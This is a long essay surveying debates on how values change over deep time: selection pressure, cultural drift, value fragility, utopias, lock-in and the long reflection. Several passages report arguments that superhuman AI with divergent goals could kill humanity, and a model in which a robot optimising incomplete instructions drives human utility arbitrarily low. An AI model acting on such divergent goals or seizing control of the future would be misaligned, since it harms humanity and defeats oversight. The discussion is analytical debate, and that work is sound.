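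If this is right, a value can be suppressed for thousands of years, as forager values were under farming, and still come back when circumstances change. But Hanson calls the account only plausible, and some of the changes it describes may not be changes in final values. For example, a farmer who never travelled may have wanted to but lacked the money.

Hanson extends the argument to the far future in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution favours creatures that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Humans do this clumsily, through a jumble of habits and desires they barely understand. The jumble worked in the settings where it evolved, but in new and varied settings, a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them. He therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know plainly that they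 value having more descendants.

Politics would redirect this process without ending it. If a world government rationed reproduction, people who were good at gaining influence over it would have more children. Having whole communities or work teams reproduce as units wouldn't help much either, because the ones that reproduced most would still prevail.

Hanson also warns that a value can be popular now and still fail to last. If someone is making the colour purple more common, but the habits and beliefs that led her to promote it are dying out, purple will eventually decline too. He applies the same reasoning to generosity. A person who builds a useful bridge instead of raising a family helps her neighbours now but leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges later.

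The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met expanding aliens. He also thinks a society that stood still in a changing universe would risk slow decay, keeping its old values while its influence shrank. He doesn't think stopping or slowing evolution is worth it, and he has long been used to the idea that distant descendants will be weird.

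The claim about decay is the least developed part of the argument. Hanson measures the decline partly against what the civilisation could have become. That standard matters to people who want their civilisation to achieve as much as possible, but a society with no rivals could fall far short of its potential and still keep everything it cares about. He also concedes that there may be many stable outcomes, including some where pursuing descendants happens to serve other values too, but he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

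Hanson expects selection to work on artificial descendants as it does on biological ones. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) agrees that natural selection gave organisms their values. A distaste for bitter berries, for example, makes an animal spit out poison that would kill it if swallowed. But he argues that language models produce text for other people's purposes and have no drive to preserve themselves or compete. He may be right about the drive, but selection can start without one. Developers copy and extend the models that users like, so any disposition that makes a model popular can spread.

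### Selection against consciousness and play

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what competition might remove if it went on long enough. He imagines a time when people can upload their minds to computers, then copy and edit them. New kinds of mind could then appear and multiply much faster than humans reproduce.

In his first scenario, uploaded minds find that specialised modules do most mental tasks better than they can. Minds that hand over more tasks outcompete those that hand over fewer, until the modules do everything. The economy is then more complex and productive than ever, but if the modules aren't conscious, nobody is left to enjoy it.

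The minds in the second scenario stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that people dance, joke and make art partly because these activities are hard to fake and so advertise health and intelligence. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, such displays might no longer be worth the time they take. Minds that never played would then have a competitive advantage.

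Bostrom offers these scenarios as possibilities, to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution tends to produce things worth having. No law guarantees that consciousness or play will stay useful, and his argument holds as long as they might not. How likely they are to stop being useful depends partly on whether certain kinds of intelligence are automatically conscious, which nobody knows.

One person or country could not solve the problem by refusing to take part, because they would fall behind those who did. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could forbid the most dangerous kinds of mind, or tax them and subsidise kinds that kept what we value, so that being conscious and playful was an advantage again. It would have to act before the competitors became too strong to control.

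This remedy is the same concentration of power that makes lock-in possible, which is why Hanson opposes it. It might also fail to end selection, because the departments of a world government would still compete for staff and money, and the departments least scrupulous about how they grew might come to run it.

### Postponing what one cares about

Selection acts on what creatures do, whatever their reasons. Someone who wants descendants as an end in themselves will behave just like someone who wants them for a later purpose, until it is time to carry out that purpose. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, based a reply to the selection argument on this point in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012).

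He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can. If the Eudaimonians stopped at every star to build a good society, the Locusts would overtake them. So they spread at almost top speed until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn to making people happy.

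Storing its purpose would barely slow a self-replicating probe, which has to carry engines, machinery and a vast store of data anyway. Instructions for what to do after the journey might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, which light covers in under four days. Meteorite strikes and the uneven spacing of stars would make more difference than that, so *a* − *b* in the formula is almost zero.

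The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before this tiny gap matters. If there were endless space to colonise, the gap would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. At first the Eudaimonians would have to burn resources for speed as recklessly as the Locusts, but they could stop as the number of unclaimed galaxies fell. If neither side had wasted much by then, Shulman thinks an even split could be half as good as a universe that belonged entirely to the Eudaimonians.

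A commenter on Shulman's post accepted the argument's logic but noted how much foresight and self-control it requires. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. The probes must also copy their goals faithfully for billions of years, because a single mutant that stopped valuing happiness and travelled faster could found a lineage of Locusts. Shulman relies on error-correcting codes to prevent this, but they protect stored data better than they protect a mind that learns. Someone also has to want to pay for the project.

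Once the frontier has closed, a civilisation that turns to happiness also risks attack by a neighbour that keeps building weapons. Another reply in the comments was that interstellar distances are vast, and a threatened civilisation could at least use up its resources quickly. It would then have to abandon very slow plans, such as spending a star system's energy over trillions of years to get more computation from it when the universe is colder.

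The reply also works only for values that can be postponed, such as building happy cities. It fails for rules such as keeping the Sabbath or never exploiting a stranger, because obeying them later doesn't undo a billion years of breaking them. One commenter asked whether the probes might be sentient, and whether each one that ran out of energy would feel something like starvation. In that case the Eudaimonians would cause a great deal of suffering on the way to a happy universe. Unlike the Eudaimonians, people on Earth have no last galaxy to reach, so they have no obvious date after which they could safely stop competing.

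### The cost of trustworthy successors

If every agent could compete as hard as any other while postponing the pursuit of its own purposes, competition would stop favouring some values over others. Values and competition would then "decouple", and whatever mixture of values existed at that point would last. Both sides of this dispute accept that an agent with enough foresight would try to postpone its purposes, but they disagree about whether it can do so without any disadvantage.

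An agent that postpones its purpose has to make sure that its successors will still hold it. Checking them takes time, and some promising designs will be too unfamiliar to check. An agent that is happy for any of its successors to have power can skip the checks. Suppose checking slows the growth of a careful lineage of AI systems from 10 per cent a year to 9, while its careless rivals still grow by 10. This is the 1-point gap from the table, so the careless rivals would go from 1 per cent of the total to 99 per cent in about 920 years.

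Some founders have done well despite taking little care to preserve their values. Countries that sent out colonists often lost control of them, yet some colonies became so powerful that the founding country's language and customs spread much further than they would have otherwise. Today's most powerful societies are also not the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly.

There is also pressure to do some checking. An agent that does none may get successors that share nothing with it, and then their success is hardly its own. Lineages that pass on their character more faithfully will have more descendants who resemble them. Together, the two pressures favour an intermediate amount of checking, so values can keep changing and selection can act on the differences.

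Which side is right depends on how much time and effort the safeguards take. If the votes and resets in *AGI and Lock-in* took very little, there would be almost no gap between careful and careless lineages, and Shulman's reply would succeed. If each generation of minds had a radically new design, checking would be slow and careless lineages would pull ahead. Decoupling therefore seems more likely once there are no major inventions left to make, and least likely during a period of rapid change in AI.

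Continued competition would threaten any plan to have AI systems compete on humanity's behalf and hand over their gains later, since those systems would have to stay loyal through all the changes that winning required. But it would also wear away the values of a fanatic, or of an AI whose goal was to turn the universe into paperclips. Some traces of the minds that began the competition would survive. Animals still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since, so the choice of which minds to start from could matter for a very long time.

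### Hanson's fear that selection has grown too weak

Since 2024 Hanson has worried about almost the reverse of what he predicted in *On Evolved Values*. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he argued that people now change their norms rapidly and that reason does little to drive the changes. He thinks selection between cultures used to correct mistaken changes but is now too weak to do so.

He uses "cultural drift" for any change that comes neither from selection nor from an evolved way of responding to circumstances. This is broader than value drift, which covers only changes that nobody chose. A change that campaigners fought for can count as cultural drift if nothing tested whether it would help their society last.

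*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car on a winding road. A driver stays on the road if she can see and steer quickly enough for her speed. Similarly, a population stays adapted if it has enough different cultures, and the bad ones fail often enough, to keep up with changes in its surroundings and its own norms. Three centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change. War, famine and disease often struck them, and neighbouring cultures soon replaced any that went wrong.

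Hanson thinks all of these conditions have since worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. Nation states merged their local cultures into a few hundred national ones, and the world's elites have increasingly merged those into one. Cultures rarely die, so selection works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

He makes an exception for anything individuals can easily vary by themselves. Technology and business methods still improve quickly because firms try many things and the bad ones fail. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as when to marry or how long to stay in education. Falling fertility is his clearest example of harm. He is less sure about other examples, such as mental illness, drug addiction and excessive spending on medicine.

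Much of Hanson's evidence that cultures decay when nothing selects among them also comes from firms. A chief executive can dismiss almost anyone and can make a fortune by repairing a bad culture. Yet on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson and his host guessed that only about a third of such attempts are even claimed as successes. Industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. Hanson reasons that if leaders with this much power and incentive usually fail, nobody is likely to steer the culture of a whole civilisation. The comparison is suggestive, but a firm that has lasted ten years was probably unusually good or lucky at the start, so some later decline is only a return to the average.

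People who welcome recent changes in norms usually say either that circumstances have changed or that we have learned something. Contraception, for example, removed one reason for discouraging promiscuity. Hanson accepts that such explanations are sometimes right, but says it is hard to find the new fact or argument people supposedly learned. He adds that selection has tested the old behaviour but not yet the new. This is a reason for caution, though an untested norm may still be an improvement. His guess that a thousand untested changes will be harmful overall depends on his view that most ways of running a society work badly.

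If nothing changes, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to nearly stop. Groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would inherit the world within a few centuries. They would then grow rich and peaceful, merge into a new shared culture and begin to drift too.

### How his position changed, and what critics say

Hanson's two arguments are compatible. *On Evolved Values* is about the effects of strong selection over a very long time, and the newer essays are about what happens while selection is weak. In both, he thinks the groups that reproduce will dominate the future. But his attitude has changed. He used to be calm about the prospect of strange descendants and thought that stopping evolution would sacrifice too much. Now he wants to protect things he loves in his own civilisation, and he has written that he feels betrayed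 by his culture.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If a badly adapted culture dies out and a better adapted one replaces it, selection has worked as it should. The harms Hanson lists are harms to people who like technology and liberal societies, so he could simply say that such societies are shrinking and that he wants them to last. Hanson agreed, replying that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christianity from replacing it. He said he takes an outside view only to show people that their culture is in danger, and added that the fall of a worldwide culture would do damage almost everywhere.

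Hanson can't appeal to adaptation alone, because the Amish are well adapted and he doesn't want them to take over. He has to argue that his culture contains things worth saving and could become fertile enough to survive without losing them. A writer who interviewed him for *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* found this somewhat circular, suggesting in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that the wish to protect sacred parts of a culture from selection may be what is killing it. Hanson told the interviewer that truth-seeking, which is sacred to him, will probably be among the losses. The interviewer doubted this, because finding out the truth is so useful, and thought that something like monasteries might preserve it more easily than reforming cultural evolution could.

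The forecast that innovation will collapse is easier to dispute. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas. Charles Jones, who developed one of these models, says his results suggest a possibility and are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd said he would worry if the population were down to 100,000. Hanson answered that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

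Hanson agreed that human-level AI, if cheap enough, could keep the economy growing as the population shrank, but he doubted it would arrive in the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. The interviewer thought this very pessimistic given recent progress. But AI might not repair cultural selection. *Our Big Oops* says that AI systems would add to it only if they were free to develop their own cultures, separate from human ones. The new selection would then favour cultures that suited AI, and human values would have to compete with them.

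Commenters on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubted the fertility projections because much can happen in 50 to 100 years and most people like having children, so birth rates may recover. A narrower growth gap could delay an Amish majority by centuries, and if the gap closed, the Amish would never become a majority.

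## The case that a small change in values can lose most of what matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a small change in values could make the future almost worthless by our standards. Suppose that after a few thousand years of competition and drift, our descendants still love their friends, enjoy music and hate cruelty, but no longer care about one or two things that matter to us. Most people would expect us to find their world only slightly worse, but on Yudkowsky's view it could have lost nearly all its value.

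### Minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that shares nearly everything people value but lacks this wish. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever, throughout all the space it can reach. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a great discovery when it has done neither. A third values everything people do except experience itself. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't certain that this last mind is possible, because consciousness still puzzles him.

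He accepts that people could lose some values without ruining the future, but he claims that losing any one of several others would ruin it.

Yudkowsky thinks the dislike of repetition is a human peculiarity that we can't expect every intelligent mind to share. A mind that maximises some quantity has reason to try new things only while it is likely to find something better. After that, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. People enjoy novelty for its own sake because evolution turned it from an instrumental value into a final one.

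He concludes that people can't let go of "the steering wheel". Valuable things exist because someone who values them creates them, and most possible minds would not. If human values disappeared, nobody would be left who wanted to bring them back. But he doesn't want the future to look like the present. He thinks a good future would be full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He wants them to inherit morals and also "metamorals", the standards by which people judge and revise what they value.

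Natural selection is an awkward exception to Yudkowsky's claim about how valuable things arise, because it produced the first creatures capable of joy and friendship without aiming at either. He calls this morally miraculous, which suggests that nobody should count on it happening again. However, we judge the results of evolution by values that evolution gave us. Creatures with quite different values might think they had been just as lucky, so we can infer little from our own satisfaction about how rare such results are.

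### Adding and multiplying

How much we lose from a small change in values depends on how the parts of human value combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, and we score a future on each as a percentage of the best possible. We could then rate the whole future by averaging the scores, multiplying them, or taking the lowest one.

| Scores on the ten parts | Adding | Multiplying | Weakest part |
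|---|---|---|---|
| All at 98% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| All at 80% | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

If value has ten parts and each survives at 80 per cent, adding them leaves 80 per cent of the value, but multiplying them leaves about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power). Anyone who finds one experience repeated endlessly worthless has a reason to reject simple adding. But that isn't a reason to prefer multiplying to the weakest-part rule, because both give zero when one part vanishes. The two rules give different results when the parts erode gradually, which is what usually happens in cultural change.

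The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument in *An even deeper atheism* and mentions Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are all very specific kinds of slight difference. Yudkowsky has also claimed more generally that if we begin to change an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future falls rapidly. The boredom example doesn't support this, because a mind that was merely harder to bore than ours would repeat its favourite experiences more often than we would like but would still go on to other things.

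### Goods that nobody counts

Even when values simply add up, a powerful agent can do great damage by pursuing only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose instructions mention only some of them. The human's utility rises with every attribute, but the attributes share limited resources. Once those resources run out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score.

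If the world eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the robot's instructions ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could still sacrifice a little more of it to gain something that counts towards its score.

The main theorem is that the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Among the achievable states that give the human at least that level of utility, consider the one that scores highest on the robot's objective. The robot can still raise its score by using up more of the missing attribute. Since no state in the set scores higher, doing so takes the human below the given level.

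The guarantee holds only if, for every level of utility, the achievable states that reach it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the human stays at that level. If one good could grow forever and make up for the loss of the others, the human might do well even with incomplete instructions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, then levels off and drops quickly.

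The size of the loss depends heavily on how low the neglected goods can fall. With these numbers, the best outcome is 5 of each good, for a total of 20. If no good can fall below zero, the system finishes with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best total. With ten goods under the same kind of limit, leaving out one would lose only about 5 per cent of the best total, but it would lose everything if the goods were multiplied together rather than added.

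If total value is the sum of separate goods, a change in values can be catastrophic only if it affects a good that can become strongly negative. Community well-being could become strongly negative if the system set people against each other, and so could freedom from suffering, but variety in music probably couldn't. On this view, we would lose much less if our descendants stopped caring about music than if they stopped caring whether anyone was in pain.

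### Utopias that fall short

Yudkowsky mostly considers futures in which something has obviously gone wrong, while Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, consider futures that look wonderful. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all very happy and free to live as they like, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. They ask whether this future would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as valuable as the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

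Such a world might fail the test in many ways without its inhabitants noticing. If they own digital minds as property, they may be wronging most of the population. But if they give those minds the vote, the minds may soon outnumber them and decide everything, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. People also disagree about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, a future of friendship, struggle and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a future full of blissful machines loses nearly everything if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. These theories have similar practical implications today because money, health and education help people on all of them, but a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between them.

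Moorhouse and MacAskill explain this with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than 75 per cent of the others is worth only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. If that is the best feasible future, about 1.5 per cent of futures are mostly great. If the model averaged the five factors instead of multiplying them, about 69 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

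It also matters whether the five factors are independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about suffering and population. If all five rose and fell exactly together, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, even with the factors multiplied.

They support the model with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except that she has chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem may leave her overall well-being closer to average than to excellent. The example is convincing for pain, which can spoil the enjoyment of everything else. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to every good, since hardly anyone thinks that the lives of people who have never cared for music are nearly worthless.

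Yudkowsky also means something different by losing "most of what matters" than Moorhouse and MacAskill do. He says that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. They measure a future against the best that humanity could achieve, which on some views is enormously valuable. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of that best, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A participant in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best need not be barren. Our own world might score that low even without any harm or pain.

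This way of measuring rests on choices between gambles. Calling the best future more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia means being willing to give up a guarantee of that utopia for an even chance of the best future or extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. Many people would refuse the bet, and on this measure, refusing it means thinking that the common-sense utopia is mostly great.

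Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument gives reason to fear fixing values early as well as letting them drift. If a very good future requires getting many separate questions right, present-day values are probably wrong about some of them. They list a generation locking in its unreflective values as one way to lose most of what the future could be worth. They also worry that values could drift until they were worthless.

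### Does the argument prove too much?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all. According to Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias, they think we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want in other conditions. It would have been very hard to predict that natural selection would produce people who like ice cream and have sex with contraception. They argue that an AI may likewise end up with strange desires and the power to act on them, and that most of the desires it might have would lead it to kill us.

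Hanson replied that these arguments "prove way too much" because they apply to any descendants, human or artificial, that selection or training has changed. We could divide future creatures into a small group called "us" and a much larger, more powerful one called "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, so by the same reasoning we should expect "them" to kill "us", and we should try to prevent "them" from existing.

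Some people told him that AI is different because its values might change faster. He answered that cultural change should be quick too, and that he saw no reason to measure change in years rather than by how much happens to the creatures concerned. Others said human desires are harder to reshape, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that we can learn nothing about an AI's later desires from its training, and that all our influence must come at the start. People might have a long period in which to watch how AI systems behave and reward the behaviour they like.

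A commenter on his post replied that most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine will break it. Someone who understands engines and means well can change the design successfully, while a series of random changes to the blueprint will surely ruin it. In the same way, the commenter argued, valuable things can survive into the future if beings who enjoy them deliberately create others who will enjoy them too.

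This is a good answer to the charge that the argument rules out all change, but it leaves open whether human descendants will change this carefully. The decline of lineage, unlike abolition, was not deliberate. By the commenter's own reasoning, such unplanned change should be worrying in humans too.

Hanson's position is also weaker than his reply suggests, because his own fear of cultural drift rests on a similar idea, that untested changes do harm overall. Random changes can improve a design when something tests the results, as natural selection did with hearts, but only by the standard of that test. Selection tests whether a society survives, which is Hanson's standard, so it can reassure him. It can't reassure Yudkowsky in the same way, because his standard is whether the society's future is worth having.

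Readers continued the argument about prediction when a forum user reposted the Overcoming Bias piece in January 2026. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable because animals evolved rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new products can trigger a detector without providing what it evolved to find. If that is right, developers could foresee similar failures in AI systems and prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald thought this approach worked for ice cream but not for peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. He said developers could use it to predict that an AI's desires will probably differ from what they intended, but often not to predict what those desires will be.

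### Whether other people are strangers too

Carlsmith's best candidate for a more formal argument for fragility is an idea called "extremal Goodhart". Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people ordinarily face but disagree about the much larger range that someone searches when optimising very hard. An option that is perfect by one set of values might be no better than a random one by the other.

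Searching hard isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose two people score a million options, their scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.9 throughout. By the second person's scores, the first person's favourite will on average be 90 per cent as far above the mean as the second person's own favourite. A catastrophe requires the correlation to break down among extreme options. Carlsmith says defenders of fragility need to explain much more about when and why that happens.

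Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that nearly all moral systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but that they lead to very different places when taken to extremes. A utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant jewelled cubes. Even classical and negative utilitarians, who often think alike and belong to the same communities, have very different ideals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so their ideal is a universe of bliss, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible, so theirs is an empty universe.

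Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplied good experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of ruined futures. Unless those friends would change their minds on reflection, their ideals are as bad by his standards as those of an AI that wants only paperclips. The same reasoning could apply to two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure, or even to one person before and after she fell in love.

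Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He calls it a deeper "atheism" because it puts no faith in any heart but one's own, and he argues that some common assumptions about AI lead towards it. Yudkowsky thinks that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so an AI that tries to make its goals consistent could end up with almost any goals. Soares expects the first such AIs to be messy tangles with no clearly separate goal. Carlsmith replies that human minds are like this too, and that people resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on small accidents. Anyone who trusts other people but not AI needs to explain what difference justifies this.

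Hanson charges that people who worry about AI "other" it, treating it as alien because they fear a changed future. Carlsmith finds parts of this charge implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. If a difference in values is enough to make AI untrustworthy with power over the whole future, most humans may be untrustworthy too. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining any agent, human or artificial, as a dictator who optimises everything.

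### Shared biology, limited wants and limits on optimisation

Humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and ways of growing up, which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith objects that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough. He also thinks it would be convenient if most people's values came together after reflection, but that this is so far unproven.

Shared biology may still help more than he allows. Nearly everyone gets bored, feels pleasure and cares whether some things are real, although people give these different weights. Suppose the value of a future is the amount of one good multiplied by the amount of another, and we would divide resources equally between them. Descendants who preferred a 70–30 split would still achieve 84 per cent of the best possible value by our standards. With a 90–10 split they would achieve 36 per cent, and if they dropped one good, they would achieve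 nothing. So even in this model, moderate differences in emphasis lose far less than dropping a good does. This offers little reassurance about Carlsmith's friends, who may lack one of the values on Yudkowsky's list, or about descendants who redesign their own minds.

Another hope is that people's wants are limited. Someone who wants a good life for herself, her family and her community would need almost none of the universe, and might leave the rest to others. Carlsmith calls this a convenient assumption too. He also asks why developers couldn't give AI systems limited wants, if limited wants solve the problem among humans.

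Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the correct moral view puts a low enough limit on value to make good futures easy to reach. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, everything humanity does is a tiny part of the total, so value still grows almost in proportion to the resources we use. The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. If we then add up good and bad things separately, a huge civilisation soon reaches the limit on good things, while its bad things, even if rare, may be numerous enough to cancel most of the value. Good futures become easy to reach only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that approach has major problems.

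That argument is about which moral view is correct. Even if it is right, people's actual wants could be limited, which would make it easier to divide resources between people with different values. But a person content with one planet would still need protection from a neighbour who wants every planet.

Limiting optimisation seems more promising. In the recommendation example, the system made things better before it made them worse, so the designers could have stopped it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who regularly revises the robot's instructions can, at least in theory, end up better off even if the robot is as unhelpful as its instructions permit. They also consider instructions that refer to the whole state of the world and could include a penalty for having too large an impact on it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several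 that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

Revising the robot's instructions works only while the people revising them still care about what it has neglected. If they stop caring about diversity, they will have no reason to restore it. Restraint may also be a disadvantage when rivals don't practise it, for the same reason that careless lineages can overtake careful ones.

Carlsmith notes that people with different values already live together without agreeing on a common goal. Laws, incentives and other people's power stop any one of them from remaking the world. He warns that dividing power isn't enough, since a world split between AI systems that wanted staples and thumbtacks might be little better than a world of paperclips. People who care about good things don't need to rule, but they do need enough power to protect those things.

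A reader of his essay argued that adding agents with different values need not be bad for us. Population growth constantly adds such agents and reduces everyone's share of power, but the reader doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He made an exception for AI systems that were warlike or naturally united against humans. The comparison also requires that the newcomers have something to gain from dealing with us. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so much more powerful than humans that we would have almost nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend ourselves.

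## The case for letting later people revise our values

Even Yudkowsky, who fears that small changes in values could ruin the future, wants our descendants to inherit the standards people use to judge and revise their values. Other writers make revision central. They think present values are probably wrong in places and that nobody can yet say where, so they argue that people should secure a good process of revision and leave the values themselves open.

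Suppose that a good future depends on answering twenty moral questions correctly, and that we have a 90 per cent chance of being right about each. If those chances are independent, we have only a 12 per cent chance of being right about all twenty, so fixing today's answers would probably make at least one mistake permanent. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people have often been wrong about how to live, they should protect their freedom to change their minds, even while they act on their best current views.

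The appeal to past mistakes is weaker than it looks, because we judge earlier generations by our own values, and they would seem mistaken to us even if values had changed at random. People in the year 2500 may think us backward only because their values differ from ours. To show that a change was an improvement, we need other evidence, such as evidence that the earlier people would have accepted the reasons for it. But defenders of revision need only claim that some ways of changing one's mind are better than others and that a society can encourage those. They don't have to claim that most change is for the better.

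### The long reflection

Ord sets out the best-known plan in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other irreversible disasters to a very low level and keep it there. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection. It would act on its conclusions only afterwards, perhaps by settling other star systems or redesigning its own minds. The order matters because a safe civilisation can reconsider a wrong answer before acting on it, but probably can't correct the mistake after filling the galaxy with the wrong kind of mind.

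Ord hopes the reflection would end in the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. If they don't, he would settle for the answer everyone would reach through an ideal process of reflection. If people would still disagree after that process, he would look for the future that best reconciled their remaining views. He thinks humanity can act before it finishes reflecting, as long as it has enough confidence in its general direction before each irreversible step, so some steps could come much earlier than others.

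Carlsmith similarly thinks our civilisation should become far wiser before it makes irrevocable choices about its long-term course. He thinks it would be nowhere near ready to make them in a hurry, even with help from very capable AI systems. He adds that the process must also be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

AI might shorten the reflection by doing much of the thinking. Stefan Torges of Forethought says that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". In an afternoon, an AI system could compare every argument ever published about how to raise children. But if people also have to live with a new way of raising children before they can judge it, judging it will still take decades.

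### The lock-in paradox

A society that kept every option open would leave one faction free to seize power, fix its own values and end further reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill therefore argues that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. His candidates include free speech, fairly free movement between societies, limits on lying and brainwashing by the powerful, and rules that stop any single culture from becoming dominant.

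Rules like these leave much more open than a fixed set of goals would. A ban on brainwashing, unlike a ban on atheism, permits nearly every way of life. But such rules aren't neutral. Someone who believes heresy sends people to hell will not see free debate as a fair starting point, because it puts souls at risk while the debate goes on. She could reasonably say that supporters of the long reflection have already settled the question she cares about most.

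The fixed rules may also be wrong, and if nobody can change them, they are the one thing the reflection can't correct. A society could allow amendments but make them slow, for example by requiring two large majorities fifty years apart. A single generation's enthusiasm then couldn't overturn the rules, but a movement that lasted fifty years could. The nightwatchman proposal involves the same choice between a code that blocks moral progress and a code that rogues can amend.

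### What makes a change legitimate

Revising values requires a way to tell correcting a mistake from losing a value. People find out what they care about partly by trying things, which makes it hard to tell whether they have discovered a value or acquired one. Some people think the distinction is easy because only instrumental values should ever change. They argue that new facts can show that a policy doesn't work but not that a final value is false, so a rational person would keep her final values for good. That may be right for an agent who knows exactly what her final values are.

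Three common tests of whether a change in someone's values is legitimate are whether she would endorse it after reflection, whether anyone manipulated her into it, and whether she made it in response to good reasons. The tests agree about easy cases but disagree about others.

| Change | Would the earlier person endorse it on reflection? | Free from manipulation? | A response to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
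| Anna gives up meat after hearing arguments about animals | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A small child learns to share | She has no settled view yet | Unclear, as she can't consent | Partly |
| A drug makes a killer kind against his will | No | No | No |
| Duties to the lineage fade over centuries | Disputed | Largely | Unclear |

Whether someone endorses a change in her values may depend on whether she is asked before or after it. Her approval afterward proves little, because successful brainwashing produces it too. Her approval beforehand is better evidence, but requiring it would rule out changes that she could not have appreciated in advance. For example, someone who has never cared for music can't fully judge what she would gain by coming to love it.

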